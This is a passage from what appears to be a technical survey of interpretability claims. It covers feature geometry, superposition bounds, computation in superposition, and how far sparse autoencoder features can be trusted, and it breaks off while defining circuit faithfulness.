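*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) identifies concepts that no single direction captures. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and so do the months of the year. Intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use the circles to do arithmetic with days and months, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

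Engels and colleagues define when a feature with several dimensions is irreducible, to address the possible objection that a circle is just two directions because it lies in a plane. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active together, like breeds of dog. A circle doesn't split into independent parts because, whichever way one turns the axes, knowing one coordinate of a point on it leaves at most two possible values for the other. Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also define two scores for how nearly a feature splits.

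This definition also tacitly assumes the ordinary inner product, because it allows rotations but not shears. If a network stored two independent, evenly distributed quantities along directions 45 degrees apart, the definition would count them as irreducible, even though a change of coordinates separates them. The circles would remain irreducible even if shears were allowed, because a shear turns a circle into an ellipse, whose coordinates are not independent either.

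Engels and colleagues reject only the claim that every representation lies along a line. They still call their circles linear in the sense that each lies in a flat subspace with few dimensions. The circles are therefore counterexamples to "all features are linear" if a linear feature must be one-dimensional, but not if it can span a plane.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, depart further from single directions. They divide the activation space of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into between 1,000 and 32,000 regions. Each region has a centre μ and a local subspace with ten dimensions, and they describe an activation by its region and its offset from the centre. A broad concept such as emotion covers several neighbouring regions, including one for happiness and one for surprise. To steer, they move an activation x part of the way towards a centre:

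x → (1 − a)x + aμ, with a between 0 and 1

The claims that happiness is a region and that it is a direction imply different interventions. If it is a region, an intervention should pull every activation towards the same place, whereas if it is a direction, a steering vector should move every activation by the same amount.

The regions work well in practice. Steering Gemma with their centres gave roughly twice the median score of steering with sparse autoencoder features. In a test of finding and editing the part of an activation that encodes an entity's continent, the regions scored 85.7%, compared with 71.7% for sparse autoencoders and 84.2% for the best supervised method. However, they scored 80.2%, compared with 92.0% for the best supervised method, at locating the variable that points to the right option in a multiple-choice question.

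Shafran and colleagues then removed the local subspaces and kept only the centres. This barely affected the geography results but cut the multiple-choice score from 80% to 39%. The best description seems to vary between concepts, which counts against any claim that all concepts have the same geometric form.

### Superposition in the smallest case

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced the small network that much later work on superposition builds on. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives its formula as

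x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the values of the features. The matrix W compresses them into fewer numbers, and its transpose Wᵀ expands these back to the original length. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and the list of constants b so that the output x̂ is close to x. Most features are zero for any given input, and the rest have random values between 0 and 1.

The smallest case has two features and one number to store them in. Let W = (1, −1) and b = 0, so that the network stores x₁ − x₂ and outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is exactly right. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, they are 0.5 and 0, and both are wrong. This small example depends on all of the model's conditions:

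- **Known features.** The researcher supplies x₁ and x₂ and can check the output against them. Nobody has such a list for a language model.
- **Sparsity.** If each feature is active with probability p, the expected squared error is p²/3. The network could instead store only x₁ and always guess the average for x₂, with an error of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing the number is better only if p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1 the errors are about 0.003 and 0.031.
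- **Independence.** If the two features always occur together, with unrelated values, sharing has an error of p/3 and is worse at every p.
- **The loss.** The threshold of 4/7 comes from squared error, and another measure of error would move it.
- **The ReLU.** Without it, the first input above would give 0.8 and −0.8.

The ReLU also affects whether the features count as represented. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines a feature as being in "linear superposition" if a linear decoder recovers it with an R² (the share of its variance that the decoder explains) of at least 1 − ε. The feature is in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder does. In the example with p = 0.1, the best linear decoder has an R² of 0.5 and the ReLU decoder has about 0.95. With ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9, so both features are in non-linear superposition. If only linear decoders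 were allowed, neither feature would count as represented.

Neurons can also respond to unrelated features without superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) takes two features on perpendicular directions and rotates them by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but there are still only two features in two dimensions. Researchers who infer superposition from such neurons also need the premise that there are more features than dimensions.

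### What counts as a feature

The superposition hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone defines "feature". If any subspace counts, as it does for Joshi and colleagues, then any layer with at least two dimensions has more features than dimensions, whatever it has learned, because a plane contains infinitely many one-dimensional subspaces. If we instead count only features that can take any combination of values and that a linear readout recovers without error, d dimensions can hold at most d features, so superposition is impossible.

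The interesting definitions are in between, and they allow some error or restrict which features can be active together. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, compare three of them for features that are either on or off:

| A feature counts if | Condition |
|---|---|
| a plane separates the inputs that have it from those that don't | The gap can be arbitrarily small |
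| a linear readout is within ε of its value | This must hold for every input |
| a linear readout followed by a ReLU is close to its value | Only the average error, over all inputs and features, must be small |

The choice affects what the next layer can compute. A layer of neurons can compute whether two features are both on if they meet the ε condition with small enough error, but Hänni and colleagues prove that this can be impossible if the features are only separable.

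Even the ε condition admits features that the network never uses. Hänni and colleagues prove that in a wide enough layer with random weights, a linear readout can tell whether any two given inputs are both on, provided that few inputs are on at once. This layer was never trained to combine inputs, so if a feature only has to be readable, networks have huge numbers of features in superposition before training starts. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a successful probe may not be strong evidence that a model uses a concept. A definition of "features the model uses" therefore needs a condition about interventions.

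### How many directions fit

People often support the superposition hypothesis by pointing out that a space with d dimensions has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. Garg and colleagues include the standard proof. Take vectors whose entries are +1/√d or −1/√d at random, so that each has length 1. The overlap of two such vectors (their dot product) is the average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far such an average strays from zero, it exceeds e in size with probability at most 2 exp(−e²d/2). Among N vectors there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps by more than e is below

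N² exp(−e²d/2)

If N is at most exp(e²d/4), this is at most 1, so there is some choice of N vectors without a bad pair. This number does grow exponentially with d if one fixes e. But at a given width, it depends enormously on e. For d = 4096:

| Largest overlap allowed | Vectors the argument guarantees |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.1 | about 28,000 |
| 0.05 | about 13 |

The last figure is far too low, since a 4,096-dimensional space contains 4,096 exactly perpendicular vectors. At an overlap of 0.05, the argument gives more vectors than there are dimensions only above about 15,400 dimensions.

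The space has room for far more than the 13 vectors this proof guarantees. One larger set combines the 4,096 vectors that have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere with 4,096 mutually perpendicular vectors whose entries are all ±1/64, which exist because 4,096 is a power of 2. No two of these 8,192 vectors overlap by more than 1/64, or about 0.016. Still, anyone who cites the exponential bound for a particular model should check how many vectors it guarantees at that model's width.

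How much overlap a network can tolerate depends on how many features are active at once, because their interference adds up. With k other features active, each at full strength and with an overlap of at most e, the error in reading a feature can be as large as ke. That requires all the interference to have the same sign. For random vectors much of it cancels, and Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, put the typical size at around √(k/d). For d = 4096 this gives:

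| Active features | Largest possible error at overlap 0.1 | Typical error for random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.16 |

Telling a feature that is on (1) from one that is off (0) requires an error below 0.5. To guarantee this for every combination of k active features, the overlaps must be at most 1/(2k), which is 0.1 for five features and 0.05 for ten. The random vectors are therefore certain to work for about 28,000 features if five can be active at once, but for only 13 if ten can.

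Better constructions can raise these numbers, but Garg and colleagues prove that they cannot remove the problem. If a linear readout has to work for every combination of k active features out of m, k² log m dimensions are enough, up to a constant, and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. Adding a constant and a ReLU to the readout makes no significant difference. If any decoding algorithm is allowed, only about k log(m/k) dimensions are needed. This gap is their main reason for separating the claim that a network writes its features linearly from the claim that it can read them linearly, which earlier work often treated as equivalent.

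The gap between k² and k also appears when we accept less certainty, because typical interference grows with √k rather than k. As with the Higgs potential, the order of the quantifiers matters. Finding directions that work for every combination of active features is much harder than finding ones that work for nearly every combination, and the usual wording of the superposition hypothesis fits both.

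### Computing in superposition

The claims so far require only that the network store features and read them back. A stronger claim is that it also computes in superposition, meaning it computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons.

Hänni and colleagues study a task they call universal AND. A network receives m inputs, each on or off, with at most s on at once. For each pair of inputs, it must output whether both are on. One neuron per pair is enough, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, but that takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons.

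Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, again with a constant of −1. Averaging all neurons connected to both input 3 and input 7 shows whether both inputs are on. Each of these neurons outputs 1 if only those two inputs are on, and 0 if only input 3 is on. Other active inputs can change the output of neurons connected to them, but if few inputs are active, this affects few of the neurons in the average, and the result stays within ε of the right answer.

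With this method, the number of neurons grows only as a power of log m. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows as √m, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper's abstract gives m^(2/3) for this case, a weaker bound that is consistent with the theorem. For circuits with many layers, m^(2/3)s² neurons per layer are enough, with an extra layer after each step to clean up the errors. This result holds for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep the circuit sparse.

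These results concern large m. The proof sketch for the simplest case uses about (log m)⁸/ε² neurons. If the unstated constant is 1 and the tolerated error ε is 0.1, this is more than one neuron per pair until m reaches nearly 400,000. Hänni and colleagues list the reliance on large m as a limitation, along with the restriction to on/off features and the assumption that features are sparse. They consider it an open question whether features in real networks are sparse.

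Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, construct a network that computes m′ chosen pairwise ANDs without error, using about √m′ log m′ neurons and a constant number of layers. They also prove that for a broad class of such problems, any network needs at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters, so their construction is close to the best possible.

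Adler and Shavit's lower bound is consistent with the much smaller networks for universal AND, which has about m²/2 outputs. The bound covers tasks where the weights have to record which pairs to compute. Universal AND computes every pair, so its weights don't have to record a selection.

The two constructions also differ in how they control errors. The method of Hänni and colleagues keeps readouts approximately linear, while that of Adler and Shavit applies a threshold after each stage. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), a network of width d can emulate circuits of width about d^1.5 with the first method and nearly d² with the second. Either way, the number of features a network can compute grows as a power of its width, while the number it can store grows exponentially, a gap that Newgas (2025) highlights in *Compressed Computation*. Evidence that a model stores many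 features is therefore not evidence that it computes as many.

Li and colleagues have since calculated more precisely how wide the stored vector that every AND reads must be. They assume that features have random directions, that k of the m features are active at random, and that each AND has its own readout unit. If k is small enough compared with m, the required width is 2, 4, 8 or 16 times k log m. Optimizing the readout's threshold reduces it. The width also depends on what "the network computes these functions correctly" means. Requiring the expected number of wrong outputs to go to zero takes twice the width of requiring only that the chance of any wrong output goes to zero. This is because many outputs fail together in rare cases, which raises the expected number but hardly affects the chance.

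### A claim that had to be restated

All of these networks are designs on paper. In 2025, Braun and colleagues described a toy network that seemed to have learned to compute in superposition through training. It appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions, one for each input, with 50 neurons. Its error was lower than if it had handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, who first reported their result in 2025, found another explanation. The network has a connection that carries the inputs past the neurons, and this connection is noisy, so it mixes them slightly. The effect is the same as training on the target

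y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M makes each output depend a little on the other inputs. The network's advantage grew with the size of M and vanished when they removed it. The directions its neurons had learned also lay mostly in the subspace of M's 50 largest eigenvalues, where M has its largest effects. A solution they built from M alone had a similar pattern of errors, though it didn't match the trained network, so part of its behaviour remains unexplained.

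The claim "this network computes 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons" therefore had to be revised to "this network reduces its error on a target that also contains Mx". A formal statement would probably have exposed the problem earlier, though this is inference. A formal claim that a network computes a function has to specify the function, and M is part of the target this network was effectively trained on.

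*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) revives a version of the original claim. Without the extra connection, M is zero, and a network trained on squared error still handles half the inputs and ignores the rest. Training on the fourth power of the error instead probably produces computation in superposition, because this loss penalizes large errors more heavily.

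Suppose a network can have either an error of 0 on 50 outputs and 1 on the other 50, or an error of 0.8 on all 100. The sum of squared errors is 50 for the first option and 64 for the second, so squared error favours ignoring half the inputs. The sum of fourth powers is 50 for the first and about 41 for the second, so a fourth-power loss favours spreading the error. Whether a network computes in superposition can therefore depend on the choice of loss, which a short description of the result might omit.

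### Likely outcomes

Nobody has fully formalized these claims for trained models, so most of the verdicts below are inference from the definitions and experiments.

| Claim | Likely outcome | What the exact version needs |
|---|---|---|
| This concept is a direction in this model | Restated as a numerical bound | The sense of "direction", a set of counterfactual pairs or test inputs, and a minimum alignment or accuracy |
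| These two concepts have perpendicular directions | No fixed truth value until someone chooses a definition | An inner product and a reason for it |
| All concepts are single directions | False if the circles for days and months count as concepts | A rule for when a plane counts as one feature |
| This model represents more features than it has dimensions | No fixed truth value until someone chooses a definition | A definition of "feature", a decoder, an error tolerance and a limit on how many are active |
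| Exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions fit | Stands with added conditions | A fixed overlap and a growing number of dimensions; at a given width, a number |
| A network can compute more functions than it has neurons | Stands with added conditions | Sparse on/off inputs, an error criterion and a large enough network |
| Braun and colleagues' network computes in superposition | Probably false | The actual training target, including M |

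The row on representing more features than dimensions matters most for language models, but it is also where formalization would settle the least. After choosing a definition, a researcher still has to find the model's features without a list of them.

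## Claims read from sparse autoencoders and transcoders

To find a language model's features, researchers usually train a second, simpler network to stand in for part of the model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation vector h from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. A transcoder takes the input h of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, also from a few active entries. The two have the same form but different targets:

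SAE(h) = D φ(Eh + b) + c ≈ h

TC(h) = D φ(Eh + b) + c ≈ MLP(h)

The encoder matrix E and the constants b give every dictionary entry a score, and the function φ sets most of the scores to zero. This function can be ReLU, which zeroes negative scores, or TopK, which keeps only the k largest. The decoder matrix D has one column per entry. The output is a constant vector c plus the sum of the active entries' columns, each multiplied by its entry's score. One SAE that Ladner and Althoff study has 24,576 entries for GPT-2 small's 768-number vectors, with about 74 active on average.

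Training minimizes the squared error, often with a penalty on the total activation of the entries z₁, z₂ and so on:

‖h − SAE(h)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

Researchers hope that if a model stores its features in superposition, the sparse entries will separate them. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) points out that the training objective depends only on one layer's activations, not on how the model produced them or what it does with them next.

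To label an entry, researchers usually give a language model some texts that activate it and ask for a summary. They then reason as follows: entry i is active on this text, its label is "Golden Gate Bridge", so the model represents the Golden Gate Bridge here. As people usually read it, this inference needs four assumptions:

- The stand-in matches the model.
- The dictionary is unique, so another training run would have found the same entry.
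- The entry is indivisible, so it stands for one feature and not a combination of several.
- The label also fits texts that nobody sampled when writing it.

### Matching on average and matching everywhere

SAEs match their models well by the usual measures. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) replaced activations in GPT-2 small with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model's predictions got. On a scale where 0 is as bad as replacing the activations with zeros and 1 means no damage, their largest SAE scored 0.98. This score is an average over ordinary text, so errors on particular inputs could still be large.

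Ladner and Althoff's δ-equivalence instead limits the error on every vector in a set H of activations. For an SAE, it requires that

|h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every h in H

For a transcoder, the difference is MLP(h) − TC(h). H is the smallest box that contains the model's activations at one chosen word across several rephrasings of a sentence from Wikipedia.

A network verifier then passes the whole box through a network that computes the difference. The verifier handles linear steps exactly and encloses each nonlinear step between two parallel lines. The resulting set contains every possible difference and usually some impossible ones. That set gives a certified upper bound on the smallest δ that works, while a search for bad inputs inside the box gives a lower bound. For one-word changes at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median lower bound was 0.055 and the median upper bound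 was 0.225. Lean proofs cover the steps that Ladner and Althoff added to an existing verifier, but not the verifier itself.

They certified a δ below 1 for the SAE at layer 1 of GPT-2, which is about as much as paraphrases changed the model's own residual stream. In later layers, they doubt that the SAE still allows meaningful interpretation, because the bounds grow. Both the upper and lower bounds grow, so a loose verifier is not the only cause. Transcoders generally have larger gaps than SAEs, as expected, because a transcoder has to imitate a computation while an SAE only has to copy its input. The SAEs for the other model families also became less faithful with depth.

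Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer 6 SAE with a loss that penalizes the size of the verifier's output set. This reduced the certified bound by about 90% and the average number of active entries from 74 to 14. But the median bound was still about 50, compared with a median box radius of about 0.7, and the bound was above 870 for a quarter of the test sentences.

Retraining also doesn't always help. When Ladner and Althoff put a box of radius 0.01 around every sentence, retraining raised the median bound from 11 to 30. With a radius of 0.1, it lowered the bound from 320 to 95. The retrained SAE is apparently less accurate at the original sentence but more stable around it, so whether it is "more faithful" depends on the set H.

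Ladner and Althoff built each layer's box separately, from sampled activations. To verify the whole model, they would have to show that each layer's possible outputs fit inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are still about five times too small for this.

### Perfect reconstructions with the wrong entries

Even a δ of zero would settle only the first assumption. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) proves results for both SAEs and transcoders and shows that a stand-in can have zero reconstruction error without recovering any of the true features.

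A small example shows how. Suppose a model has two features that are never active together, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). An SAE has three entries with the directions

(1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2

and uses them for both encoding and decoding, with a ReLU. The first feature activates the first two entries at 0.71 each, and they add up to exactly (1, 0). The second feature activates the first and third entries, which add up to exactly (0, 1). The error is zero, but no entry corresponds to either feature.

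A penalty on total activation would rule this solution out, because it uses 1.41 units of activation while the true features use only 1. But the same penalty can favour the wrong entries. Suppose the model represents "blue" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), and the SAE has room for a third entry, "blue square", at (1, 1)/√2. The SAE can rebuild the activation (1, 1) from "blue" and "square" with a total activation of 2, or from "blue square" alone with 1.41. Leask and colleagues use colours and shapes to explain why larger SAEs may learn combinations. Six entries are enough for three colours and three shapes, but nine combined entries allow a sparser code.

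An activation doesn't always determine the values of the features it encodes. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in which three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, while the second and third share a dimension and point in opposite directions, so the model stores only (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly the right directions gives the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It misses the third feature and makes the first look like the strongest, although its reconstruction is perfect. No other method could do better from this vector alone, because feature values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same vector.

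Cui and colleagues prove that SAEs recover the true features if these are extremely sparse and never have positive overlaps. In the limit they consider, almost every input that activates any feature activates only one. They conclude that SAEs generally fail to fully recover the features outside this case.

### When a sparse code is unique

Statisticians and engineers studied a simpler version of the uniqueness question long before SAEs. Given a fixed dictionary of vectors with length 1, when does an activation have only one sparse code? *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) presents a 2003 theorem by Donoho and Elad. Let m be the largest overlap between two dictionary vectors, meaning the largest absolute value of their dot product. If a code has fewer than

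(1 + 1/m)/2

active entries, no other code with as few active entries gives the same vector.

The proof is short. Suppose two different codes with at most k active entries each give the same vector. Their difference w has at most 2k nonzero values, and Dw = 0. Let wᵢ be the largest of these values in size. The dot product of Dw with dictionary vector dᵢ is also zero, so

wᵢ = −Σ wⱼ (dⱼ·dᵢ), summed over all j other than i

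The right-hand side has at most 2k − 1 nonzero terms, each of size at most m|wᵢ|, so 1 ≤ (2k − 1)m, or k ≥ (1 + 1/m)/2. If k is smaller than this, there cannot be two such codes.

The overlap m can't be very small if a dictionary has many more entries than dimensions. For N entries in d dimensions, the Welch bound is

m ≥ √((N − d)/(d(N − 1)))

With 32,768 entries in 768 dimensions, m is at least about 0.036. *The Sparsity Gap* (2010) gives the simpler estimate 1/√d, which is also about 0.036. The limit is then about 14.5, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active entries. The SAEs discussed here usually have 30 to 75 active entries.

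A code that exceeds the limit can still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The limit depends on the pair of dictionary entries that overlap most. If just two entries overlap by 0.7, the guarantee covers only one active entry, however well separated the others are. A sharper test uses the spark of the dictionary, the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent. A code is unique if it has fewer active entries than half the spark. For random vectors in 768 dimensions, the spark is 769, so this test covers up to 384 active entries. But *New results on sparse representations in unions of orthonormal bases* (2024) notes that computing the spark is NP-hard in general. The test also applies only to exact reconstructions, which SAEs don't achieve on language models.

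Typical recovery can also be much better than the guarantee. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* describes an experiment with artificial data built from 4,096 random vectors in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. The largest overlap between such vectors is typically about 0.19, so the guarantee covers only about three active entries. Yet two runs of an improved SAE agreed almost perfectly on the dictionary and the active entries. A standard TopK SAE did badly on the same data, partly because its entries cannot represent the negative values that the artificial features could take.

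### Theorems about learned dictionaries

Donoho and Elad's theorem assumes that the dictionary is known. An SAE has to learn it, so uniqueness also has to cover the dictionary itself. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* calls an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the entries. The paper proves this under the following conditions:

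- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every activation with an error of at most ε.
- For almost any two inputs, the entries active on either of them are close to perpendicular as a group.
- Entries occur in enough different combinations. For example, no two entries always appear together.
- The activations vary enough within each combination.

The two dictionaries and codes then become identical as ε goes to zero. SAEs for real models are far from this limit. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the standard SAE had an error of about 17% of the activation's squared length. The variant with the lowest error was slightly less stable between runs than the standard SAE, which the paper attributes to difficulties in training.

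A second theorem in the paper shows that fixing the dictionary need not determine the codes. There is a dictionary for which every sufficiently accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that sometimes activates different entries. The theorem does not show that SAEs learn such a dictionary. The evidence that codes are unstable in practice comes from experiments.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that their training algorithm recovers every true feature if the activations are sparse, non-negative combinations of features from a particular statistical model. The algorithm adjusts each entry's constant in b to control how often the entry is active. Applying the theorem to a real language model requires assuming that its activations follow this statistical model, which the theorem doesn't show.

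The choice of method affects how many features are recovered, even when the data are built to meet the usual assumptions. Tang and colleagues generated activations in 768 dimensions from 1,000 known features, each absent 99% of the time. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some entry's encoder vector was above 0.95. A TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of the features, a transcoder 23.6%, and a ReLU SAE none. The transcoder's figure depends heavily on the strict threshold, since its best matches had an average similarity of 0.84. The ReLU SAE's best matches averaged only about 0.2.

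### Two runs of the same SAE

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested uniqueness by training two SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. Each SAE had 32,768 entries and was trained on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

The order of entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose matched the entries of two SAEs one-to-one, in the way that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the entries were shared. When they trained nine SAEs, about 35% of an average SAE's entries had no match in any of the other eight. Two SAEs for Llama 3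 8B, with about 131,000 entries each, shared 30%.

The overlap fell as dictionaries grew, but it rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an activation penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier work had found over 90% of entries shared between smaller ReLU SAEs for GPT-2. The claim that SAE features depend on the seed therefore also needs to specify conditions, such as dictionary size, training length and SAE type.

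Some of the unshared entries had accurate labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 when used to predict which texts activate it. Its partner in the other SAE responded to something unrelated. However, entries that appeared in more of the nine SAEs had higher label scores on average, so an accurate label is some evidence that another run would find the same entry.

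Similar dictionaries can also produce different codes. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, the matched dictionary vectors of two standard SAEs for Pythia-160M had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But on a typical input, only about 23 of the 40 active entries were the same. Allowing negative activations raised that number to about 31.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. Entries that reappear across seeds carry most of the information for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones have little effect individually. The unstable entries still reflect low-dimensional subspaces that different runs reproduce. The circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found suggests how this could happen. Two SAEs could both recover the plane that contains the circle but divide it into different directions.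 Only the plane would then be unique, but the inference from a label relies on a single entry.

### Entries that come apart

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 entries. To compare two sizes, they added entries from the larger SAE to the smaller one. If an entry improves the reconstruction, it contains information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and the combined SAE includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they treated an entry as new if its cosine similarity to every entry in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

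By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest SAE were new compared with the smallest, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, so the absence of an entry for X is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent X.

Other entries in the larger SAEs resembled several entries in a smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". To test whether such entries can be split into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary vectors of a large SAE. It had 2,304 entries, with about four active for each vector. The second SAE split an entry for Albert Einstein into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

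The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors. In another test, GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of an entry's parts and had to choose the original entry's description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts therefore capture much of an entry's meaning, but with 45% of the variance unexplained, an entry may contain something that its parts don't.

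These results show that some dictionary vectors are close to sums of others, which counts against indivisibility under only one definition. The model could still use "Einstein" as a unit, and only experiments on what later layers do with it could test this. Like the first SAE's entries, the second's may not be unique. Engels and colleagues define irreducible features by the statistics of activations instead, so the same entry could be indivisible under one definition and divisible under the other.

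### What a label shows

A label can be accurate without showing that the model has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 entries from each SAE. It then read examples with some words marked and used each label to judge whether the marked words were the ones that activate its entry.

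In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for the random copies were similar to those for the trained models. The scores were near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

The labels for the random copies may well be correct. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so an entry can respond reliably to that word. Heap and colleagues did find that entries in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of distinct words, while those in the random copies still responded to only one or a few.

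A high label score therefore supports "this entry responds to X", but not "the model learned to represent X". Hänni and colleagues' theorem about random layers led to a similar conclusion about probes. The stronger claim needs another condition, such as a comparison with a random copy of the model or an intervention that changes its behavior.

Labels can also have systematic exceptions. Tang and colleagues describe a case where one entry responds only to Border Collies and another to all other dogs. The texts that most activate the second entry would probably still suggest the label "dog", although the entry stays inactive on Border Collies. They prove that if some encoder can give each category its own entry, another can split off a subcategory this way, and that training can get stuck in such arrangements.

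Ladner and Althoff tested whether the same entries stay active when the wording changes. They listed the 20 most active entries for a sentence, then searched the sentence's box for the activation that changed this list the most. The table gives the overlap between the two lists, averaged over layers. Overlap is the number of entries on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of 20 that share 13 entries have an overlap of about 0.5.

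| Model and stand-in | One word changed | Sentence rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, SAE | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.49 | 0.20 |

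Ordinary paraphrases may change fewer entries than the test did, because Ladner and Althoff chose words with many senses and a box can contain activations that no actual sentence produces. But a search can miss the worst case, so the true minimum overlap in a box may be lower than the value in the table.

They also calculated how many entries are certain to stay in the top 20. An entry is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest score anywhere in the box. For GPT-2's layer 6 SAE, this guarantees only 2 or 3 of the top 20 entries, even after retraining. The calculation treats each entry's range of scores separately, so the true number may be higher.

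A changed list doesn't prove that the SAE is inaccurate. The model itself changed its next-word prediction on 21% of the one-word paraphrases, and a faithful stand-in should reflect such changes. A stable list is informative only if δ is also small. An SAE that kept the same 20 entries active on every input would have perfect overlap, but we would learn nothing about the model from it.

### How the four assumptions would probably fare

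No one has formalized the whole inference from an active entry to a represented concept, so these conclusions are inferences from the theorems and experiments.

Formalizing "the stand-in matches the model" would mean restating it as a numerical bound, δ, on the error for a specific layer and set of inputs. Ladner and Althoff's certificates already have this form. The claim still needs a reason for calling a particular δ small enough, such as a proof that an error of that size can't change the model's prediction.

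The claim that the dictionary is unique is probably false for the individual entries of the TopK SAEs that Paulo and Belrose tested. A weaker version could be true, either for SAEs with almost no reconstruction error and sufficiently varied data, or for subspaces instead of single entries.

Whether the entries are indivisible depends on how "indivisible" is defined. If an entry is divisible whenever a few entries of a smaller dictionary approximate it, many entries in large SAEs are divisible. If an entry is indivisible only when it behaves as a unit in the model's later computation, the experiments so far don't settle whether the entries qualify.

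"The label fits" would also become a numerical bound, such as "entry i is active on at least 90% of the texts in D that mention the bridge and on at most 1% of the others". A computer can check this bound by running the model on every text in D, provided D is finite and someone has decided which texts mention the bridge. A label that is supposed to hold for all text without exception is almost certainly false.

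## Claims that a circuit accounts for a behaviour

A circuit consists of a model's own components, so a claim about it doesn't depend on how well a stand-in such as an SAE matches the model. The difficulty lies in the phrase "accounts for". Written out in full, the claim is:

For inputs drawn from D, using method A to ablate everything outside circuit C changes metric M by at most t.

This can still mean three things. Let N be the full model, and let M(C, x) be the metric's value on input x after ablating everything outside C with A.

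- **Worst case:** |M(C, x) − M(N, x)| ≤ t for every x in D.
- **Average gap:** the mean of |M(C, x) − M(N, x)| over D is at most t.
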